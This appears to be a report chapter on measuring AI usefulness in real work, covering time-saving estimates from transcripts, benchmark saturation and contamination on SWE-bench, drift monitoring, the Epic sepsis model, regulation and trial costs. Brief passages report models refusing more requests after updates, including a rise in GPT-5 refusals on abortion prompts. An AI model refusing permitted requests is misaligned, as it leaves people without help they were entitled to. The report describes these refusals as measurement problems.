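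A better system may also attract different work. Past conversations contain the requests that people thought worth making to the old model. If clerks start giving the new one harder letters, its live acceptance rate may fall even though it is more useful. Williams and colleagues say their results shouldn't be taken as evidence that the method can handle a large jump in model capability.

Forecasting usefulness takes a smaller sample than forecasting rare misbehaviour, because useful replies are more common. If clerks approve about half of a model's drafts, 1,000 drafts are enough to estimate the approval rate with a 95% margin of about three percentage points. A misbehaviour that occurs in ten of every 100,000 replies will appear only about 20 times in 200,000 conversations, and the 95% margin on that count is about nine either way.

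### Estimating time saved from work logs

Coding agents keep a transcript of each session, with the user's requests and the agent's work. In February 2026, METR published an attempt to estimate time savings from 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced with Anthropic's Claude Code in January. Analyzing transcripts costs much less than running a trial and doesn't require anyone to work without AI.

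A language model read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful results by hand. METR told it to ignore failed work and time spent on setting up the agent. For the time people spent with AI, METR counted the ten-minute periods in which they had typed at least one message. It then calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time with AI

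If someone was active in 12 such periods, or two hours, and the work would have taken ten hours by hand, the factor is 5. The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest factor typically had more than two agents running at once.

METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on how much more productive its staff became. The transcripts cover only tasks that people chose to do with AI. Someone who works four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings at the usual speed is 2.5 times as productive overall. People also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In a small sample, one staff member said this was true of work that made up roughly 47% of the estimated time. Specialists also work faster than the general engineer assumed in the model's time estimates.

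The model's estimates were also probably too high. METR compared them with 34 estimates by its staff and found that they typically differed by a factor of two to three, with the model usually giving the longer time. When several staff members estimated their own speedup for a few days, all gave lower figures than those from the transcripts. Self-estimates are weak evidence, but they tend to be too high. The speedup calculated from the transcripts is only a rough upper limit, because the transcripts leave out other AI tools, which may have saved even more time.

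Epoch AI adapted the method to public code by examining the changes that 41 core contributors made to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three language models estimated how long an engineer without AI would need for each merged change, and Epoch AI took the middle estimate. It then added up each contributor's estimated hours for each day. The share of these daily totals that exceeded 24 hours was 2.0% in the second quarter of 2025, 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025, and 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

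Nobody can do more than 24 hours of work by hand in a day, so such days would be clear evidence of a speedup if the estimates were right. But for a typical change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If the middle estimates were twice too high, the 8.2% would be days with at least 12 hours' worth of work, which is long but possible without AI. METR's comparison with human estimates doesn't show whether Epoch AI's estimates are accurate, because Epoch AI's models saw the finished code and not the transcripts. The rise over time is more convincing than the level, provided the models' errors stayed about the same. But it is a rise in the amount of work, and Epoch AI warns that longer or more complex changes aren't necessarily more valuable.

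### How often OpenAI's agents finish the job

OpenAI has used records of its own researchers' work to estimate how often agents succeed at the tasks people give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures from a report OpenAI published in November. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

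These averages combine tasks with very different success rates. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. A team that mainly does one of these jobs would learn little from the 46%.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. This could raise the overall success rate even if the agents didn't improve. For example, if agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, the overall rate rises from 36% to 47% when monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to two fifths. The actual rise probably reflects both better agents and better choices about what to give them. An employer benefits from either, but only better agents would be evidence that rising benchmark scores bring more useful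 systems.

The count also depends on how OpenAI treats unclear cases. In its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded and left out those with an uncertain outcome. If 40 of 100 tasks were uncertain and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest, the true success rate could be from 28% to 68%. OpenAI changed its method for the November figures, so this range only illustrates the problem.

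An agent that needs help can still save time. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. The unaided rate therefore understates how often agents are of some use, and it doesn't measure how much time they save, because it leaves out the time people spend on instructions, checking and failed attempts. OpenAI's other figures don't measure time saved either. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, but points out that running time indicates little about the quality of the work. Researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' judgement.

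### Privacy and access to the data

Conversations contain people's health problems, business plans and passwords, so developers can't simply hand them to outside evaluators. Williams and colleagues removed identifying information automatically, published only totals, and included only conversations that users had allowed OpenAI to use for improving its models. They also left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. These limits protect users but make the sample less representative. For example, it would exclude the office's clerks, who work from a business account and attach customers' letters.

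Outsiders can try the method on public data. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to make public. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models would show more of a behaviour in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than chance but not good enough to choose between similar systems. The public conversations also date from a time when people used chatbots for different things and rarely gave them tools.

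For most questions about usefulness in live use, the developer decides what to disclose and which measure to publish. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that 80.6% of a sample of individual Codex users had made at least one request worth more than half an hour of a person's work. Someone who made one such request and hundreds of trivial ones counts fully towards that figure, and only OpenAI has the logs that would show what a typical request is worth. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic instead estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. Leading means doing most of a task under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Because the two companies measure different things, readers can't use their figures to tell whose agents are more useful.

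Outside assessors sometimes get access, but with restrictions. When METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic withheld from publication much of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Organisations that use AI are better placed than its developers to measure how useful it is in their own work. An office whose clerks use an AI drafting system has every letter, draft, final version and complaint, and can link them in ways the system's developer can't. The office should tell the clerks what it records and report results for groups instead of individuals. If clerks suspect that they will be judged by how many edits they make, they may change how they edit, and the records will no longer measure the system.

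## Retesting after release and recognising when a score has expired

A validation applies to one system, one group of users and one mix of tasks. All three may change after the study ends, and a change that alters how well the system performs is called drift. For example, reviewers may find in spring that 80% of the office's drafts are good enough to send. By winter the supplier has replaced the model and half the letters concern a new product, but the manager still plans the clerks' work around the 80% figure. A public benchmark score can expire even if the office changes nothing, because developers have trained their models to do well on the test or the best models have nearly reached the maximum score.

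### Why a score stops predicting usefulness

Suppliers can change a system without replacing the model, by editing the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request), adding filters or giving the model new tools. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, point out that suppliers don't consistently disclose such changes. Their project AI Watchman puts the same questions about hundreds of topics to language models every week. In September 2025 it recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals on prompts about abortion, and the rate returned to normal a week later. A buyer who tested the model only before and after that rise would have missed it. These results are preliminary and concern politics, but unannounced changes could affect business letters too.

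Developers can also raise a model's benchmark score without a matching gain in usefulness, by training it on similar tasks or by accidentally including the test's questions in the training data. Suppose that last year, the number of usable drafts a model produced per hundred was about half its score, so a model that scored 90% produced 45. If this year's models score 90% but produce 35, the old relationship no longer holds. The office can check for this by adding each new model it tries to its table of scores and outcomes and seeing whether recent models fall below the line that fits the older ones.

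A test can also saturate, meaning that the best models solve nearly every task that has a fair solution. The remaining differences between them then come mostly from chance and faulty questions. The score still separates weak models from strong ones, but it no longer helps a buyer choose among the strong ones.

### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

SWE-bench Verified had both problems. OpenAI released it in 2024, after experts cut 1,699 SWE-bench problems to 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to determine whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures.

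Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One problem's tests required a function named "get_annotation", but its description never mentioned that name, so a correct solution that used a different name failed.

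The audit covered only problems that o3 found hard, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The maintainers in METR's study found a wrongly rejected fix for only one of 27 issues. But the 82 faulty problems in OpenAI's audit make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, and the best model was within three points of that.

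Some models did have prior information about the benchmark's problems. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, its reasoning correctly identified which version of the software had introduced a feature that the tests required but the description didn't.

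OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and concluded that higher scores no longer reflect meaningful gains in real-world ability. The evidence supports this for small gains near the top. But the audit doesn't estimate how many points the models owe to having seen the answers, and a model that scores 30% is very probably still a worse programmer than one that scores 80%.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a second audit, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. A model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests too lax to catch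 an incomplete fix, and on others the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. The broken tasks also make it harder to interpret Hua's study of developers who lost access to Fable 5, because the 10.8-point gap between their old and new models was measured on SWE-Bench Pro.

### When requests change

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied how a model performs on requests unlike those in its training. They sorted English prompts from the public WildChat conversations by date, type of user and place. For each comparison, they trained one copy of a small language model on prompts like those in the test and another on older prompts or prompts from other users or places. GPT-4o then judged which copy gave the better answers.

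| What differed from the test | Similarity of prompts (1 = same) | Comparisons the mismatched model lost | Comparisons it won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Seegmiller and Preum report that the mismatched models lost an average of 73% of comparisons. The gap was much smaller for mismatches in time than in users or places, perhaps partly because the up-to-date model trained on older prompts as well as the newest ones, so the two copies learned from similar material.

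Prompts from different types of user were more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the models mismatched by user type lost twice as many comparisons. The office therefore can't use the amount its letters have changed to work out how far performance has dropped, but a large change is a good reason to retest.

The study matters most to organisations that train a small model on their own records. Its models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and a large general model may handle unfamiliar requests better. The study compared pairs of models, so its results can't be used to predict how many more letters would go wrong. In a small sample that the researchers read, later prompts tended to be longer and to give more detailed instructions about format, a change that many offices may recognise.

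### A fixed set and a fresh sample

To detect drift, the office needs two sets of tasks. The fixed set is several hundred past letters, all of which the office runs through the system in every wave of testing. It stores each letter with the prices and policies of the time so that the right answer doesn't change. The fresh set is a new random sample of recent letters, drawn for each wave. Reviewers judge the drafts for both sets by the same standard.

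The fixed set has to stay private. The office shouldn't publish it, and its contract should forbid the supplier from training on it. The staff who write the system's instructions shouldn't see it either, because they could tune the instructions to those letters without meaning to. If the office replaces a fifth of the set each year, it should run the old and new letters together once, so it can still compare scores across years.

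Organisations can also get help with private testing from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has started a programme where they submit their own data and tasks and learn how leading models perform on them. CDO Magazine reports that NIST does not make the data available for model training. The programme will focus first on models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, so it may not suit the office's letters yet.

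### How many cases each wave needs

Suppose reviewers accepted 80% of drafts in the first wave, and the office wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 75%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of fresh letters it needs in each wave is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the earlier success rate and p₂ the later one. With 0.80 and 0.75, this is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,090 letters. The number depends heavily on the size of the fall:

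| Fall from 80% to | Fresh letters per wave |
|---|---|
| 78% | 6,500 |
| 75% | 1,090 |
| 70% | 290 |
| 60% | 80 |

An office that can review only 290 letters in each wave would miss a fall to 75% about 70% of the time. If it detects no fall, it should say that it can rule out a large decline, not that nothing has changed.

The fixed set can be smaller because the same letters appear in both waves, and only letters whose result changes affect the comparison. If 8% go from acceptable to unacceptable and 3% go the other way, the success rate falls by five percentage points, and the office needs only about 340 letters to detect it.

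Language models can give different answers to the same request, so some results will change by chance. If 15% of letters got worse and 10% got better, the fall would still be five points, but the office would need about 780 letters to detect it. The office can reduce this chance variation by running each letter several times and averaging the results. Metaxa and Engler's preliminary research suggests 15 to 25 repeats for a reliable result on one prompt. The office needs fewer repeats per letter because it only wants the average over hundreds of letters.

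### Has the model changed, or the work?

The two sets together help the office find the cause of a change:

| Fixed set | Fresh sample | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The model, or the software around it, has got worse |
| Steady | Falls | The letters have become harder, or reviewers have become stricter |
| Rises | Steady | A better model is getting harder letters, or someone has tuned the system to the fixed set |
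| Falls | Steady | The model has got worse at letters that are now rare, or easier letters hide the decline |
| Steady | Steady | Nothing large has changed |

Suppose acceptance falls from 80% to 75% on fresh letters but rises from 80% to 84% on the fixed set. It seems that improvements to the system raised acceptance by four points and harder letters lowered it by nine. This assumes the system improved equally on old and new kinds of letter. The office can check by running the current system on the fresh letters it saved from the previous wave. If reviewers accept 83% of those drafts, the system has gained three points on those letters, and the change in the letters accounts for the drop from 83% to 75%.

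Mixing unlabelled drafts from the previous wave in with the new ones shows whether reviewers have become stricter. The office should also report the margins of error. With 340 fixed letters and the changes described earlier, the margin is about 3.5 points either way. Even if the fixed-set score stays the same, a worse model could therefore still explain much of a five-point fall on fresh letters.

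### Schedule, triggers and action

Nobody has established how often to retest. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the open questions from three NIST workshops and a review of 87 papers. A sensible schedule depends on how much damage could happen between tests. If the office sends 10,000 letters a month, a five-point fall means 500 more bad drafts a month, or up to 1,500 before a quarterly test detects it. If clerks read every draft, the errors mostly waste their time. The office should test more often if letters go out unread, because the errors then reach customers.

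Some events should prompt a retest before the next scheduled wave:

- The supplier announces a new model version, or changes the system prompt, filters or tools.
- The office starts using the system for a new product, language or group of clerks.
- Corrections or complaints pass a limit that the office set in advance.
- A small weekly run of fixed letters gives an unusual result.

Before it sees the results, the office should write down how it will respond to them. For example, if acceptance on fresh letters falls clearly below 80%, clerks read every draft until the office knows why. If acceptance on the fixed set has also fallen, the office returns to the previous version. If acceptance has fallen only on the fresh sample, clerks take over writing the kinds of letter that fail most often. If acceptance falls below the level at which the old templates would serve the clerks just as well,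 the office stops using the system.

Frequent testing brings false alarms. If each of four independent tests a year has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one that year is nearly 19%. The office should therefore confirm an alarm with a second sample before it does anything expensive. It should also compare each wave with the first one, not only with the previous one. A system that loses two points every quarter may never trigger an alarm from one wave to the next, but will be eight points worse after a year.

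Even if results stay level, a better system may have appeared since the office made its choice. The office can run two or three newer models on the fixed set, then test the most promising one on live letters.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have repeated this kind of test on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) recount in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that an outside validation in 2021 and several later ones found that the first version did poorly.

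Most of these studies report the AUROC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined outside studies and found 0.65, with large differences between hospitals. Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection. These results show that the developer's figures didn't carry over to other hospitals, but they don't show that the model got worse over time.

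In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can train on their own patients' records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version produced the alerts while the old one ran unseen in the background, so both scored the same patients. The new version had a higher AUROC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. A hospital that rejected Epic's model because of the early studies would also have been relying on an expired result. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

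The new version was better but still gave staff many false alarms. When the alert level was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The level needed to catch that share ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases than it expected.

Wong and colleagues warn that the alerts may have made the model look more accurate than it was. Their definition of sepsis required doctors to have taken a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert could prompt doctors to do both. The rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. The study also didn't measure whether the new version saved lives, so it shows that the new version predicted sepsis better, but not that it was more useful.

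### What regulators and researchers ask for

The European Union has the broadest legal requirement, the AI Act's monitoring rule (current text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page). Providers of high-risk AI systems must have a written monitoring plan, collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy. The rule requires only that monitoring be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and sets no interval, sample size or threshold for action. Providers also don't have to measure whether a system makes people's work better. A tool that drafts customer letters would probably not count as high-risk.

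In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 72 wasn't postponed, but it requires providers to check their systems against the postponed requirements, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates. The Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027. Systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

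The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, including some software. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the agency approve a manufacturer's plan for changing a device before the changes are made, and it can require the plan to set performance requirements for the changed device. The section covers updates the manufacturer plans, but not changes in patients or in how doctors use the device.

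NIST's work in this area is research and guidance, not legal requirements. Rao and colleagues distinguish six kinds of monitoring, including whether a system still works as intended and how people interact with it, and they list detecting drift as an unsolved problem. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a NIST pilot with seven AI applications from five organisations. The pilot included field testing, which NIST (2025) defines as observing what happens when human testers use an application in realistic settings. This is closer to real use than a benchmark, though not as close as a field study. In August 2026, NIST published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft framework for assessing AI's real-world impact, and invited comments until 6 October.

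Metaxa and Engler want outside researchers to monitor models too. In an August 2026 article published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, they propose asking many language models the same questions every day or week and recording the answers. Researchers have to collect the answers at the time because nobody can find out later what a model would have said. The main obstacle is cost, because the work covers many models, topics and languages, and each question needs repeating. Metaxa and Engler also want legal protection for researchers whom AI companies might sue.

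Their proposal is about political information, and a record of answers can't measure how useful a model is at work. But if a public record covered ordinary office tasks, thousands of buyers could learn from it that a model had changed, and each could then run its own private test.

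## What validation costs and how much to buy

An office with a new drafting system could test it on a benchmark, have clerks judge the drafts, run an experiment, follow the clerks for six months and retest every quarter. Few organisations can afford all of this. A check is worth buying if its result could change a decision and the improvement would be worth more than the check costs, including any losses from waiting for the result.

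### What each method costs

METR paid developers $150 an hour in one trial and $50 in the next. The table uses these rates as a range for an hour of skilled work. Entries marked "est." are rough estimates, and the others come from published accounts.

| Check | People's time | Money | Time to a result | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on one existing benchmark | Little | Typically $20–280, at most $2,800 | Days (est.) | The model and the test |
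| Staff judge 1,090 pieces of AI work | 182 hours (est.) | $9,000–27,000 (est.) | Weeks (est.) | Past work, and people who know the job |
| 60 people do set tasks for a day | 480 hours (est.) | $24,000–72,000 (est.) | 1–3 months (est.) | Participants and suitable tasks |
| Field trial of 250 to 2,800 two-hour tasks | 500–5,600 hours (est.) | $25,000–840,000 (est.) | Several months or more | People willing to work without AI |
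| Trial of beginners doing biology | Four staff for over a year, plus 153 participants | $1.9 million | Over a year | A laboratory, ethics approval, several models |
| Analysis of live records | Varies | No published figure | Weeks, once records exist (est.) | Logs that only the user or developer holds |

The benchmark prices come from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) and include only model usage fees. One attempt at a SWE-bench Verified task cost between 8 cents and $32, depending on the model and its scaffolding. Running one agent on all the benchmarks in the comparison typically cost about $800, and all the runs for the public leaderboard that supplied the data cost about $40,000. Nearly all of that money went to single runs, so the data provide little information about how much scores vary by chance.

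Benchmarking costs add up quickly because a developer may need to run a test dozens of times while improving an agent. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, and that one pass through a longer test costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that benchmarking was getting more expensive overall even though the price of using a model was falling.

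More expensive models don't reliably give better results. *Video2World* (2026), a test of coding agents, estimates that running nine systems on all 222 of its tasks costs about $9,700 in model fees. The two most expensive models each cost about $14 a task and together make up about 63% of that estimate, while GPT-6 Astra had the second-highest score at about $6 a task.

A buyer who needs to rank agents, but not to estimate their full scores, can save money by using fewer tasks. Ndzomga cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% by keeping only those that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, because tasks that nearly all agents pass or fail do little to separate them. When the agents used scaffolding that hadn't influenced the choice of tasks, the best small sets still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Forecasts of the agents' full scores worsened much more, with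 R² falling from 0.90 to 0.65.

Human judgement soon costs more than model usage. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% in the share of acceptable letters takes about 1,090 fresh letters per wave. At an assumed ten minutes each, reading them takes 182 hours, or about four and a half weeks of full-time work for one person. Four waves a year take 727 hours, and having two people read every letter doubles that. Detecting only a larger fall, to 70%, takes 290 letters and about 48 hours per wave. A language model could do the grading, but that also costs money. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) repeats an estimate that evaluation can take 10% to 15% of what an organisation spends on language models in production.

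In METR's first trial of AI coding tools, developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each. At $150 an hour, their pay probably came to about $74,000, not counting the researchers' time. Stricter statistical standards would make such trials more expensive. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends allowing only a 0.5% chance of a false positive for new causal claims, instead of the usual 5%. At 80% power, this requires about 70% more tasks or participants.

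An employer can run a field study for much less, because its staff are doing work it would pay for anyway. It mainly loses whatever the people without the tool would have gained from it. One of the 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that companies often introduce products in stages already, so turning the stages into an experiment adds little expense. Specialists are harder to afford. Another interviewee used law students to study legal work because practising lawyers' time cost too much, which left open how well the result applies to lawyers.

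A larger budget can't always secure access to the same model version throughout a study. One interviewee was designing a three-month study when the model they had chosen began refusing more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. A supplier's promise to keep one version running may help such a study more than extra participants would.

### A $1.9 million trial

By early 2025, AI models had begun to outperform experts on written biology tests. On one test, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Developers had been using low scores on such tests as evidence that a model couldn't help a beginner do dangerous work. But high scores didn't show that a model could help, since a beginner might not be able to turn good answers into results.

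Hong and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2025 for Active Site, a research non-profit. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from three developers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, without human guidance. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

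Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes were too few to estimate AI's effect on this outcome precisely. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they found, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that AI gave some help. The AI group had higher success rates on four of five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This interval makes a very large effect unlikely, at least for beginners using mid-2025 models.

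A second experiment, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners biology tests on a computer. Beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those without, according to *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), which compares the two experiments. The study was small, with 10 people on the written tests and 47 on the programming tasks. Still, it suggests that adding people to a benchmark isn't enough to close the gap between scores and real-world usefulness if those people answer test questions instead of doing the work.

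The trial also revealed some reasons for the gap, which no benchmark score could have done. Participants often failed to get accurate answers for their particular problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Asking experts to predict the result would have been cheaper, but their forecasts were wrong. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists for predictions. The median forecast was a 12% success rate without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Learning the result changed participants' wider views only modestly. Of the 65 who answered again afterwards, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk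 of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it.

Luca Righetti of METR, who helped run the trial, concluded that skilled staff are scarcer than money, especially people who can organise such a study (2026). His post gives his personal views and appears in METR's *Notes*, which are for rough updates and speculation. Designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethics approval, recruiting participants and running the sessions took four people more than a year. The $1.9 million comes to about $84 for every hour that participants attended.

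Righetti compares the trial's cost with that of two biology benchmarks, one that cost an estimated $0.4 million and another that cost $2.9 million. The comparison makes the trial look like better value than it is, because anyone can rerun a benchmark on the next model. Righetti replies that models now beat most such benchmarks within months, after which the benchmarks are much less useful for ruling out risk. He also says that adding another model to a trial is easy once the participants are there. But each model needs its own group of users, and splitting 77 people between two models would have made an already imprecise result even less precise.

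Righetti also expects studies of expert teams to be harder than studies of beginners, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define. He adds that a trial may underestimate what people could achieve with more practice using AI or with better tools built around it. He therefore wants developers to prepare safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since building them can take months.

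### When the answer arrives after the model has gone

Four new leading models came out while the biology trial was running. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so a trial of this length can't inform the release. The AI group got access to two of the new models partway through, which kept the group up to date but meant the result described a changing set of models.

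Righetti proposes continuing to run benchmarks on every model and adding in-depth trials about twice a year to check whether the benchmarks can be trusted. He limits this to releases that developers can partly reverse. If a trial finds a problem, a developer can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Tests also become less useful over time. METR published a longer set of tasks for measuring agents in January 2026, and its report on that winter already described the set as nearly saturated. METR's trials of coding tools became unreliable because developers grew unwilling to work without AI.

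The size of an effect is usually the first finding to go out of date, because it depends on the model, the software around it, the users and the task. For example, the biology trial's 5.2% success rate is weak evidence of how well beginners would do with a model from late 2026. Rankings of particular models go out of date in the same way.

Findings about people and their work tend to last longer. A firm that learns how long its tasks take without AI, how often its reviewers disagree or where work queues up can use that knowledge when it tests the next model. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* presents its trial as a baseline for later ones. The internet-only group's results are the most reusable part, although they too will become outdated if search engines improve or later participants have different skills.

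Researchers can also use good records to answer questions that arise after a study ends. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reexamined the participants' conversations and notes and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only obstacle. Models from 2026 no longer made several of the serious mistakes and handled poorly written requests better. Reanalysis like this is a cheap way to update an expensive study, but only a new trial can show whether people would succeed with the better advice.

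### Try first, or adopt and watch?

In this invented example, a company is deciding whether to use an AI tool for three years. The tool costs $2 million a year. It brings in $5 million a year if it is useful and nothing if it is not. The company thinks there is a 60% chance that it is useful. The table leaves out the cost of any study.

| Choice | Result if useful | Result if not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
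| Adopt for all three years | +$9.0m | −$6.0m | $3.0m |
| Run a six-month trial, then adopt only if useful | +$7.5m | $0 | $4.5m |
| Adopt now, monitor, and cancel after six months if it fails | +$9.0m | −$1.0m | $5.0m |

The average weights the two results by 60% and 40%, so the third choice averages 0.6 × 9.0 − 0.4 × 1.0 = 5.0.

These figures assume that both the trial and the monitoring always give a correct result after six months, that the company can cancel without a penalty, that the tool stays the same, and that a dollar in the third year is worth a dollar today. Under these assumptions, a trial is worth up to $1.5 million more than adopting without any check, and monitoring is worth up to $2.0 million more. A study as expensive as the biology trial would leave the company with $2.6 million, less than it would get by adopting the tool without a check.

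Waiting six months for the trial costs the company $0.5 million, or about $83,000 a month, because it gives up the average net gain from using the tool and monitoring it during that time. If the chance that the tool is useful were below 40%, the company would lose money on average by using it during those months, so it should run the trial first. At 30%, the trial is worth $2.25 million and monitoring is worth $2.0 million.

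The trial also becomes the better choice if a bad tool would do more than $1.25 million of lasting damage in its first six months, such as by driving away customers, provided the trial is small or controlled enough to avoid that damage. Monitoring would detect the damage too late. Even an ordinary failure can be worse than having no effect. In a trial of 2,379 university students by Liu, Sweet and colleagues (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*), access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course.

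Monitoring may also miss a failure. If it detects a useless tool with probability d, and the company otherwise keeps paying for three years, its average value in millions of dollars is

3.0 + 2.0 × d

At d = 0.75 this equals the $4.5 million from a perfect trial, and at lower values of d the trial is better. The company should also run the trial first if monitoring always reveals a failure but takes more than about 13 months to do so.

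Real trials can also give the wrong result. A trial with 80% power misses a useful tool one time in five. If the company rejects the tool whenever that happens, the trial's expected value falls from $4.5 million to about $3.6 million.

A staggered rollout combines the two approaches. Suppose half the staff, chosen at random, get the tool now and the other half get it after six months if it works. If the fee depends on the number of users, the average is $4.75 million with perfect detection. That is $0.25 million less than giving the tool to everyone at once, but the company gets a comparison group. By the formula above, staggering is worth doing if it raises the chance of detecting a useless tool by at least 12.5 percentage points. It often will, because without a comparison group the company may attribute a good year to the tool.

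### How much to buy

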